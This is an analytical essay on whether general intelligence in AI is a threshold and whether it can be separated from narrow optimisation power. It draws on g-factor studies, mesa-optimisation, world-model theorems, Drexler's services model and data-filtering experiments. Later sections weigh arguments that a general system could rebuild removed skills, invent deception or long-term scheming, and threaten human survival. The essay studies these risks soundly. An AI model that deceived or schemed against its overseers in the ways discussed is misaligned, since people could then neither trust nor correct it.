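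Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but see no non-arbitrary way to weight all the possible goals and environments. People do badly at the bottom of the sea and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so they would score low if either counted heavily. It would be just as unfair for a dolphin to judge people by how well they echolocate.

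Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some respects and worse than people in others, with surprising mistakes even in its best subjects. If so, a silly mistake would not show that a system lacked great general intelligence, just as a high IQ score would not show that it had any. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an essay about the future of language models, interprets such mistakes differently, comparing the models to sleepwalkers who respond to problems they remember instead of the one in front of them. Its examples include miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and getting variants of well-known riddles wrong.

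Each explanation fits some mistakes. A model that gives the standard answer to a riddle whose wording has changed is probably relying on a remembered pattern, as the sleepwalking account suggests. But people still see optical illusions after someone explains them, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. To show that a model lacks a general ability, a critic would need to find failures that occur across many subjects and persist when the model has time, tools and a chance to check its work. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* maintains that models often repeat their mistakes even under these conditions, though it accepts that the next model may get any particular example right.

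### What correlated scores show

Psychologists have long debated whether human intelligence is one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical summary of this tendency the general factor, or g. Language models show the same tendency. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, by David Ilić (2023), analysed the test scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), also found a general factor, using 591 models and 12 tests.

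Some studies find that one factor is not enough. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the scores better than one. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found one dominant factor and a smaller one that set Anthropic's Claude models apart from others. Epoch noted that the dominant factor might exist because skills generalise well, or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once.

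A strong general factor can also appear when there is no general ability at all, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Imagine 1,000 separate mental tools, and suppose that each model has a random selection of them. Each test uses 800 of the tools, also chosen at random, and a model's score is the number of those 800 that it has. Any two tests will share about 640 tools, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.8. With 12 such tests, the largest factor accounts for

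$$\frac{1+11\times 0.8}{12}\approx 82\ \text{per cent}$$

of the variation. That is close to Ilić's figure, although no tool in this example is more central than any other.

In a note to the essay, kaarelh admits that there is "a unity to being good at things" and that this is hard to explain if thinking consists of countless different tools. Thomson's calculation removes much of the difficulty, because scores on tests that draw on many of the same tools will always be correlated. A comment under Armstrong's essay gives the example of a bad leg, which makes someone worse at nearly every sport, from table tennis to boxing, even though a good leg is not a general athletic ability.

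The correlations still help predict that a new model that does well on several tests will probably do well on others of the same kind. But the correlations can't show whether the model has one general mechanism, and a factor that varies smoothly among models is no evidence of a threshold.

### Language models and the missing breakthroughs

Ruthenis believed in 2023 that language models were below the threshold, and used a made-up variable name to explain their apparent flexibility. If you tell a model that vulpnftj = −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. It has almost certainly never seen this variable before, but it has a slot for the name of a variable and another for its value. Ruthenis suggested that models do everything this way, with slots for kinds of equation above the slots for variables, and slots for whole styles of mathematical reasoning above those. In this view, a model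 can fill its slots in a vast number of combinations, but only training can create new slots.

Gangloff and Hůla's small networks fit this picture quite well, since they handled new combinations of familiar rules but not descriptions of new rules. GPT-6 Astra fits it less well, since it invented a notation and wrote new tools for unfamiliar games. Even if Astra has a slot for "invent a notation for this game", filling slots that include inventing new abstractions is general intelligence under the four-part definition. Ruthenis accepted that enough slots would eventually amount to general intelligence, and doubted only that this was an efficient way to get there.

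As evidence, Ruthenis noted that people were using language models widely, yet no scientific breakthroughs had resulted. The models' ideas also seemed stale and less creative than a median human's. Ruthenis called this only "some evidence", but went further elsewhere in the essay, predicting that an AI without general intelligence would not contribute novel results to research and that one with it would threaten human survival.

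AI systems produced many novel results in 2026. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and he praised its "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By August, an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000, though the programmer Simon Willison noted that it had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

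The autumn results were more important. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. Trying every assignment takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had based many other results on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. A Claude model found the core of this algorithm without human input. OpenAI's models also refuted the hypothesis.

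In November, AI systems from both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. If the table has a and b in the top row and c and d below, its permanent is ad + bc, while its more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Large determinants are easy to compute, but the theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the proof the year's most important result in his field so far.

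The evidence that Ruthenis cited in 2023 therefore no longer holds. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis expected progress to continue but still predicted, tentatively, that no known line of progress would lead to AGI. In September 2025, Ruthenis published *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a research agenda meant for a future in which alignment is extremely hard and people get only one attempt. Both were published before these proofs, so they don't show how Ruthenis would interpret the proofs.

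The models may have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing, a possibility Ruthenis warned of in the 2023 essay. But Ruthenis also thought the first general intelligence might become far superior to humans within a few steps of training, because language models already use so much computing power. Instead, there has been a series of models, each more capable than the last, that can prove famous theorems but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If the models did cross a threshold, the effects were less dramatic than Ruthenis feared.

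The proofs are easier to explain if there was never a threshold for general intelligence. Models trained on human writing started with much of humanity's stock of mathematical tools, learned to combine them, and then began adding new ones. This is roughly what the culture explanation predicted. It also fits kaarelh's account, and it doesn't require identifying the first generally intelligent model.

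*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* offers a way to keep the threshold by arguing that models could automate formal mathematics without general intelligence, because proving a given statement doesn't necessarily require new ideas. Human mathematicians can keep only about seven things in mind and have one lifetime to learn, so they have to invent concepts that make hard problems manageable. A model can hold far more in its working memory and may know an obscure theorem that makes a new concept unnecessary. Inventing category theory or quantum mechanics would be a different kind of achievement. The essay gives a 5 per cent chance that leading models are already generally intelligent, and an 80 per cent chance that they never become so and cannot even automate their own development.

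The essay says that models were helping mathematicians mainly by reviewing literature and assisting with proofs, so it evidently predates the results of late 2026. How much those results should raise its 5 per cent estimate depends on how much more likely they would be with general intelligence than without it. If they were ten times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 34 per cent, and if they were equally likely, it should not change. The essay's position is close to the second case, since it says that mathematics could be automated in all of its scenarios. But it also based its 80 per cent estimate on the observation that models had never done anything innovative, which is no longer true, as the 3-SAT algorithm shows. Most experts had doubted that such an algorithm existed.

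Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof. A computer can often check a suspected software flaw too, and AI has also sped up the discovery of these flaws. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp rise in the number of known vulnerabilities, and most of the additional ones in the widely used programs cURL and OpenSSL are marked as involving AI. A system that can test its answers can succeed despite many bad guesses. Success in these areas is therefore weaker evidence of ability in subjects such as history or business strategy, where tests are slow or unclear.

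People and other software also contribute to AI's results in mathematics. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* observes that the biggest results so far have come from strong professionals who asked models to prove important things, and thinks the models lack only a "spark of genius". Jeremy Avigad directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested in mathematics because people think the key to general intelligence is combining the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision. If those people are right, generality may come from combining very different tools, which is closer to kaarelh's view than to Ruthenis's.

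Models have yet to invent a new field of science, which is the remaining argument for a threshold. This cannot show that they lack general intelligence, because very few people have founded a field either, and Ruthenis thought in 2023 that only a strongly superintelligent AI could do it on request. A more reasonable test is whether people can use the ideas in a model's proof to solve different problems. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, so they could at least separate its main idea from the details.

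## Whether generality can be separated from narrow optimisation power

If optimisation power and general intelligence are different properties, some systems should have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, finding a proof of a famous conjecture requires a lot of optimisation power, because very few possible arguments would prove it, but finding one does not show that a system could also organise a wedding.

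### Power and generality apart

Chess engines have optimisation power without generality. Suppose an engine has 30 legal moves at every turn and finds the best one 40 times in a row. Only one of the 30<sup>40</sup> possible series of choices is that good, so the engine has shown about 196 bits of optimisation power. It may examine millions of positions, but it evaluates them all by standards that its programmers or its training fixed beforehand, and it cannot work out how to do other tasks, such as running a shop.

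Natural selection is far more powerful than an engine and harder to classify. Suppose one protein in a trillion can do a particular job in a cell. Finding one takes 40 bits of optimisation, so a bacterium with 1,000 such proteins represents 40,000 bits. Selection's results are also much broader, including eyes, wings and immune systems. Breeders can direct it towards new goals, such as sweeter maize, by choosing which plants reproduce. But selection cannot build and use an abstraction. It favours whatever reproduces best in present conditions, so it cannot leave a gap in a plan and fill it later. Nor did the evolution of a good lens in squid speed up the evolution of lenses in fish.

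A postman who looks after a friend's flower shop for a week has the opposite combination. By Wednesday he has noticed that some customers are buying for funerals and others are on their way home from work, and he orders stock for each group. He uses the cold cabinet without knowing how it works. He hasn't yet planned for a wedding on Saturday, and he means to ring his friend about it. Any florist would make more money, but he could have got by just as well for a week in a bakery.

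Suppose there are 64 sensible ways to run the shop that week. A florist who finds the best one scores 6 bits, and the postman, who finds one of the best 16, scores 2. We can't learn what he has and the engine lacks by comparing his 2 bits with the engine's 196, because, as *Measuring Optimization Power* explains, the calculation starts from a ranking of outcomes, and a ranking represents one goal.

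Repeating the calculation for many goals can reveal the difference, but the average alone is not enough. Suppose chess is one of 20 jobs. If the postman manages 2 bits at each job, he averages 2 bits. The engine gets 196 bits at chess and none at the other 19, so it averages 9.8. But the postman's lowest score is 2, while the engine's is 0. Someone also has to choose the 20 jobs, which is the problem Majumdar raised about every claim of generality.

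The number of bits also depends on what would have happened without the optimiser. People often explain the measure by saying that a result has 19.9 bits if it would take a million random tries to find something as good. *How to measure optimisation power* questions what counts as a random try. For the postman, it could be a random choice among the 64 sensible ways to run the shop, or a random series of muscle movements, almost none of which would unlock the door. Counted in muscle movements, his week comes to far more than 196 bits.

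He therefore lacks optimisation power only in comparison with florists. The 2 bits leave out most of what his general intelligence contributed, because whoever listed the 64 options had already zoomed out for him. Generality also can't be completely separated from optimisation power, since a mind that could not hit any targets would not be general.

### One method for any set of rules

Ruthenis thinks that power and generality stop being separable once problems are hard enough. The 2022 essay *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* begins with a network that learned to play CoinRun, a video game whose levels varied in layout but always followed the same rules. Researchers who examined the network could interpret almost nothing except the layer that located objects such as coins and buzzsaws. They suggested that networks develop interpretable features only when the training is varied enough. Ruthenis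 adds that without this variety, a network can rely on a messy set of heuristics suited to one game.

If the rules vary too, and the network has to play 1,000 different games, it could learn separate heuristics for each game and cues for recognising which one it is playing, but this would take a lot of memory. Ruthenis compares such a network to 1,000 specialists with a manager who decides which one plays. The specialists' methods have little in common, so a summary that covered them all would drop the methods and keep only the fact that each specialist wins. A system based on that summary would take any set of rules and choose actions because they lead to winning, which makes it an optimiser.

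Ruthenis argues that the many levels of the real world are like the 1,000 games, since each level has its own rules and no mind can have heuristics ready for all of them. Mathematics also has levels, which is why people can use the cosine function without going back to the axioms of set theory. Ruthenis concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be a general optimiser, even if its developers teach it only mathematics. When a reader asked how this could apply to a calculator, Ruthenis replied that the claim was about theorem-provers that might have to invent new fields.

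This inference from a description to a method is too quick. The description "it wins" is true of all 1,000 specialists, but it doesn't help in winning the next game. Training still has to find a method that works under new rules and fits within the available memory and time.

Ruthenis thinks generality itself makes this computationally feasible. In the comments, Ruthenis calls an optimiser "general by definition", and efficient because it can switch to whatever description suits the problem. If it were given the position of every atom in the Solar System and asked where the Earth would be in a year, it would treat each planet as a single point to calculate the answer. A reader replied that a square circle is also square and circular by definition, and that a system that has discarded most of its information is no longer fully general.

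The reader is right about a system that permanently discards the information. A system that keeps it, or can collect it again, can treat the Earth as a point when predicting its orbit and return to the details when predicting the weather. But storing or collecting that information takes resources, so Ruthenis needs a reason to think that the general method uses fewer resources than the specialists.

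### When training favours search

For that reason, Ruthenis turns to a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Good performance always takes some optimisation, but it can happen at two times. Training can tune heuristics that the finished network simply applies. Or training can produce a network that searches for a good action each time it meets a task, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer". In the model, the optimisation that benefits each task is

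$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Training supplies P bits of optimisation in total, and there are N kinds of task. The network does x bits of optimisation at run time, and producing a network that can do this takes f(x) of the P bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits tune heuristics and must be divided among the N kinds of task. The run-time search does not have to be divided, because the network can use all x bits on the task at hand.

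Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², so that each extra bit of search is harder to produce than the one before.

| Kinds of task (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total per task | Total with heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1 |

The best x is half of N until search takes up the entire training budget, which happens at about 63 kinds of task. Search hardly matters with 10 kinds, but with 100 it more than triples the total, and the best network has no tuned heuristics.

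Hubinger and colleagues give plants and animals as an example. Plants behave simply because evolution had to prepare them for many different conditions without giving them the ability to work out what to do. Animals with nervous systems can use what they perceive to choose an action on the spot, and humans can find good plans in places unlike any their ancestors knew.

The table supports the separation as well as the merger. A system with one task reaches about 1,000 bits on it, while the best system for 1,000 tasks reaches only 31.6 bits on each. If this is roughly how training works, developers who care about a single task should build a narrow optimiser, which will be much more powerful at that task than a general one with the same training.

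The results also depend heavily on the assumptions, many of which Hubinger and colleagues call questionable. One assumption is that every kind of task needs a completely different policy. In practice, heuristics often carry over from one kind of task to another, like Wentworth's rule of looking for a free hour before planning anything else. If 100 kinds of task overlap so much that they amount to only 10, search adds 2.5 bits instead of 21.6. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N, the number of kinds of task, is vague, because one can divide an environment more or less finely.

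They also assume that the effort needed to produce a searcher doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that optimisation looks much the same everywhere. Chess programs suggest otherwise, since their search works well because it relies on a way of judging positions that is useful only for chess. The effort may also rise faster than x². If it rises as x³, the best total for 100 kinds of task is 13.8, not much better than the 10 from heuristics alone. Training might also fail to find a search procedure at all, because it improves a network in small steps and a partial search procedure may be no better than none.

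Leela's chess network is a partial test. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network playing chess well without a separate search program would plausibly have to learn something like search internally. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network does look ahead, but it also uses heuristics that sometimes override the right answer. The model allows for this mixture, since the best x for 10 or 50 kinds of task leaves some of the training for heuristics.

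Search can also be useful without varied tasks, because it may be the shortest way to describe a good policy. Suppose a network must solve one maze with 10,000 left-or-right junctions. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze it is given might take only 2,000. If training favours short programs, it could produce a general maze solver after training on just one maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could have a similar effect, since a system that can reason about how people pursue their aims might use the same reasoning to pursue its own.

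These are good reasons to expect some powerful systems to search at run time, but weaker reasons to expect general intelligence, because the model counts only the bits that search contributes, not how the network obtains them. It would count x in full even for a network that tried moves blindly until it found a good one. The maze solver is general across mazes, but the argument doesn't show that it can form a new concept.

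### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest mathematical link between generality and power. It proves that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training.

The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. A goal is either a list of conditions to meet in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of conditions in the longest list.

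The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. It counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ (delta), if its chance of achieving any goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model, in this setting, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If n is greater than 1, an outsider can work out an estimate P̂ for every such probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

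$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 and is competent up to depth 101, an observer can infer this figure from its choices to within 6.8 percentage points. At depth 10,001 the margin is 0.7 points. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the observer can still infer the figure to within 6.8 points, provided the agent maintains that standard up to depth 901.

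The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent has to push the door ten times and can aim either for the door to open at most r times or for it to open more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. When r is 2, the door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most twice and a 62 per cent chance of opening more than twice, so a good agent bets on more than two. When r is 3, the chances are 65 per cent for at most three and 35 per cent for more than three, so it bets on at most three. The switch shows that the door typically opens about three times in ten. This method uses only the agent's choices, so the agent can remain a black box.

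An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to choose the better bet in both cases. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could choose the worse one, because 38 is more than half of 62. It would also take more pushes to determine the door's probability.

The result is different for agents with only immediate goals. To get a door open on the next push, an agent needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but not whether that door opens 30 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about how large any of the probabilities are. An agent can therefore perform perfectly on a wide range of one-step goals without a world model.

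The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and their choices yielded more accurate models, with the average error falling roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

A good world model is enough to work out a good plan for any well-defined goal, so an agent that is general in this sense has the knowledge it needs to become powerful. It may still lack the computing power to use that knowledge, just as knowing the rules of chess is not enough to play perfectly. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

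The theorem also reveals little about abstraction. Its states describe the environment at the finest level of detail, and no mind with limited computation could be competent at every goal involving the grains of pollen in a flower shop. At best, the theorem applies to the postman at the level of customers and bouquets, and only if events at that level follow fixed probabilities of their own. An agent can also remain ignorant of rare events. If the door has a 0.1 per cent chance of coming off its hinges, the permitted error at depth 101 is almost five times that chance.

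*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem now covers agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, although their choices then reveal the probabilities less precisely. It also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in.

An agent can be lost and still have to know how its world works, which seems odd. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof concern the true states and have no deadline, so the agent can eventually reach the door by wandering at random. The only decision that matters is which bet to take at the start, and the agent may win without ever finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could see, it might do perfectly without knowing the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate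 the result.

Cifuentes also shows that a much less general agent is enough. In this proof, each goal offers only two lists of conditions, such as the door opening on the next push or staying shut for several pushes in a row. Each push opens the door 30 per cent of the time, so it stays shut for three pushes 34 per cent of the time and for four pushes 24 per cent. A perfect agent therefore chooses three failures over an opening, but an opening over four failures. From these two choices, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 27.6 and 31.8 per cent. As the runs get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

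This makes the theorem stronger but less relevant to general intelligence. If an agent needs a world model to do well on a small family of bets about doors, then having a world model does not show that it can do much else.

### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general capability does not require a general agent. A chemical company can build and run a plant even though no employee has mastered all of organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. He expects AI to develop similarly, as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job, with other services to coordinate them.

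Drexler pictures the possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. A narrow service covers a small patch, and a matching system sends each task to the tile it falls on. If a task falls in a gap, a broader and slower service trains a new narrow one to cover it. If that fails too, the task goes to services that do AI research and can develop new training methods. Drexler regards the whole collection as a general artificial intelligence, although no part of it has to be an agent with broad aims.

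This answers Ruthenis's remark that 1,000 specialists and a manager could not play game number 1,001. They could not play it straight away, but a service could train another specialist. The delay might matter. The office manager in Leeds had to use the idea of a tilt limit the same afternoon she learned it, so she could not have waited for somebody to collect examples and train a tilt-limit service.

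Drexler's proposal also relocates general intelligence more than it removes it. A service that can develop a service for any new task has to work out what matters about that task, which is what the four-part definition requires. He could reply that this work can be divided among specialists, as it is in a research laboratory. General intelligence would then belong to the organisation rather than to any single agent, but he would not have shown that an organisation can be general without general intelligence.

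Drexler also argues that optimising a system harder for a limited task reduces the range of things it can do, although people often assume the reverse. Abilities that don't help with the task use up money and computing time, so strong optimisation removes them, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, he expects that an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. It may know a great deal about history and chemistry, because that improves its translations, but it will apply this knowledge only to translating.

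The argument holds where each ability requires extra computation and contributes nothing to the others. It has been a poor guide to the leading language models. Drexler found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Seven years later, versions of GPT-6 Astra did well at both unfamiliar games and research mathematics. When many tasks draw on the same knowledge, one large model can require less computation than a thousand small ones.

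Drexler's picture still applies within such systems, in a different form. He cites a 2017 translation network in which a manager component passed fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts", which specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. Astra also wrote a route-finding program to get through a maze, which amounts to developing a narrow service on demand.

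### The price of full generality

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more general argument about computational demands in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind's goals and its intelligence can vary independently. The idea fits an agent built from three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each plan would cause, a reward function that rates the results, and a planner that looks for the plan with the best rating. Such an agent could be given a new goal by replacing only the reward function.

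Many systems that learn from rewards instead learn directly which actions lead to reward, so the goal is mixed in with everything else they have learned, and a policy that suits one reward may be terrible for another. If the system also learns its picture of the world from a single reward, it never picks up information that only other goals would need, and nobody can recover it later. Engineers accept these drawbacks because planning every action from scratch takes a huge amount of computation.

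To see when each design needs less computation, suppose that training a policy for one goal takes 100 units and using it takes 1. Building a world model and planner takes 500 units and making each plan takes 10, but they work for any goal.

| Work to be done | Separate policies | World model and planner |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, 1,000 times | 1,100 | 10,500 |
| 100 goals, 5 times each | 10,500 | 5,500 |

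A system can also combine the two by planning when a task is new and saving the result as a habit if the task recurs. *Orthogonality is expensive* treats the fully separate design as one end of a range and places people and powerful neural networks somewhere in the middle. How steeply the computation required rises with generality would then help determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many specialised ones.

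Richens and colleagues' theorem supports part of this argument. An agent that generalises to many long-term goals must learn a world model, so becoming general is at least as hard as learning how the world works. An agent with one goal can avoid much of that learning.

A fairly general mind can still be worth the resources it needs. The article *general intelligence*, which defends the concept, argues that it is a fallacy to dismiss humans' ability to learn many more subjects than chimpanzees as unremarkable just because human intelligence has limits. The same reasoning applies to the resources that generality requires. The postman needs to be ready only for the jobs that a human world is likely to contain, and many of those jobs draw on the same knowledge, as the errands on Beth's map do.

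### Where the goals come from

A reader of Ruthenis's 2022 essay asked what would cause a general optimiser to choose its actions for their effects on the real world. Ruthenis answered that an optimiser needs some measure of its performance in any environment, or it could not tell that walking was better than twitching at random. It could also restate its goal in each new environment's terms, just as it can keep tracking the Earth after modelling it as a point. But Ruthenis granted that a mathematics engine would not necessarily decide that its goal applied to the physical world.

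However, a measure of success can come with the task. The postman judges his week by the flower shop's takings because his friend asked him to look after the shop, and he stops caring about them when he hands back the keys on Sunday. A theorem-prover can measure success by whether it has proved the current statement, then wait for another. General intelligence requires a mind to work towards whatever measure it is given, but this does not show that it keeps a goal from one task to the next.

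The mathematical results cannot fill this gap because they assume goals from the start. Richens and colleagues define an agent as something that receives a goal and acts on it, so their general agent is retargetable by definition. Legg and Hutter's agents collect rewards by definition, and Ruthenis's optimiser picks actions because they lead to winning. In the model of Hubinger and colleagues, training selects networks for performance, so it is reasonable to expect that any search they learn will have a goal. But this selection does not determine what the goal is, or whether the network would pursue it outside a task.

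The four-part definition assumes less. Planning past gaps requires a goal, but a person can also leave gaps in an explanation. A geologist can explain how a valley formed by zooming out to ice ages, treating a glacier as a black box and leaving one puzzling layer of gravel for later, without trying to change the valley. One could follow Ruthenis and count each step of the geologist's reasoning as a step towards the goal of understanding. In that sense general intelligence implies goal-directedness, but only because all deliberate thinking does, and it does not follow that the geologist wants anything to happen to the valley.

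A general system's behaviour does not always reveal whether it has a lasting goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a policy cannot be uniquely divided into a goal and a method of planning for it. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Watching the player in more situations does not help, because both explanations can fit everything the player does. Richens and colleagues can infer what an agent knows from its choices only because they set the goal themselves and assume that the agent is good at reaching it. An observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its competence needs a further assumption about how it plans, or evidence from its training and internal workings.

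## What the separation does for arguments about AI risk

A chess engine can hit very small targets without endangering anybody, because all of its targets are on a chessboard. Several arguments about AI risk start from this observation. They share the claim that a powerful system becomes dangerous once it is also general, and their conclusions are about what developers and governments can do. Four of these arguments are set out below, premise by premise, with the premise that depends on general intelligence in italics.

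### Removing dangerous skills

Developers who want a safe AI system might try to leave the dangerous skills out. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that this can't work:

1. A dangerous skill, such as deceiving people, consists of simpler abilities that are also useful for harmless work.
2. *A system with general intelligence can put those abilities together again, whatever its developers removed.*
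3. So developers cannot make such a system safe by removing skills.

Ruthenis says that removing a skill from a system without general intelligence means deleting the heuristics that carry it out, but a general system can develop new ones. Ruthenis thinks nobody can build a general AI that can design nanotechnology but can't plot, just as nobody can build one that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

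The comparison is fair when the system can work out the missing skill from what it still knows. A cook who knows about flour, yeast and ovens can work out how to make bread without a recipe. But she can't work out which mushrooms are poisonous, because people had to learn that by eating them. Under the four-part definition, a system also has limited computation, so it may not be able to rebuild a skill even when it has the necessary knowledge.

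O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and filtered the training text for some of them. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect vocabulary, about 8 per cent of the documents. The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that are harmless but closely related to the dangerous material.

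The filtered models knew much less about these topics, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore by retraining. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about the missing topics, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. However, they could still use the missing information when somebody included it with the question, just as the cook can avoid the poisonous mushrooms once she has a field guide.

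These results count only slightly against Ruthenis, because the models were weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. They also did not train the models to act as agents, so the models had little chance to recover missing knowledge by investigating.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, filtered the training data of a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model belongs to the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), and is more than 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks because it planned to let anyone download the model, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking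 skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. It also scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one.

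This doesn't show that the model rebuilt a skill it had lost. The filter may have missed some material, or the model may have learned most of what it needed from ordinary code. Supporting Ruthenis would require showing that the model worked out a missing technique for itself. Broad ability also does not always bring hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested K3 on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and that it did much worse than the leading US models. Its safeguards did not explain the gap, since it helped with the attacks without objecting.

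The argument therefore holds for skills that follow from what a system already knows, but not for knowledge that requires new observations. Deception is probably one of those skills, since anyone who can work out what other people believe is close to being able to mislead them. A system that could run its own experiments might gather this knowledge, but that would take time and equipment, and people would have a chance to notice.

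### Too narrow to be useful, too general to be safe

Developers might instead build a system that does research and nothing else. Ruthenis calls this an incoherent design:

1. Useful research requires inventing new abstractions and working with them.
2. *Only general intelligence makes this possible, and a system either has it or lacks it.*
3. A system with general intelligence can also invent deception and long-term scheming.
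4. Such a system threatens human survival unless somebody has solved alignment.
5. So every system is either useless for original research or an existential threat.

Ruthenis applies this even to mathematics. Mathematical fields deal with objects that behave in drastically different ways, so a system that could invent a new field could master unfamiliar abstractions in general, including those needed for scheming. A system that couldn't invent one would not be much use. Ruthenis draws the same conclusion about AI systems that developers hope will help solve alignment.

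In 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved VP ≠ VNP without causing human extinction. A defender of the risk argument could say that these systems are not general and only recombined what people already knew, but would then have to give up the claim that such systems are useless for research, because the results were new and important.

The defender could also say that the systems are general but weak. Ruthenis accepts that this is possible and that such a system could not easily take over the world at first. But then there is a stage between useless and deadly after all, during which people can use and study the system.

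A better reply is that the systems may be dangerous but not yet have had the strength or opportunity to do great harm. A few months without a catastrophe are poor evidence against that. If a system had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of getting through the first six months without one. This reply defends a weaker claim than Ruthenis's, which was that building AGI without solving alignment "is certain to kill us all".

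The all-or-nothing premise has little support. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose views on alignment Ruthenis largely shares, reject it on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. Without that premise, a system can be general enough to do some original research but still too limited to threaten human survival.

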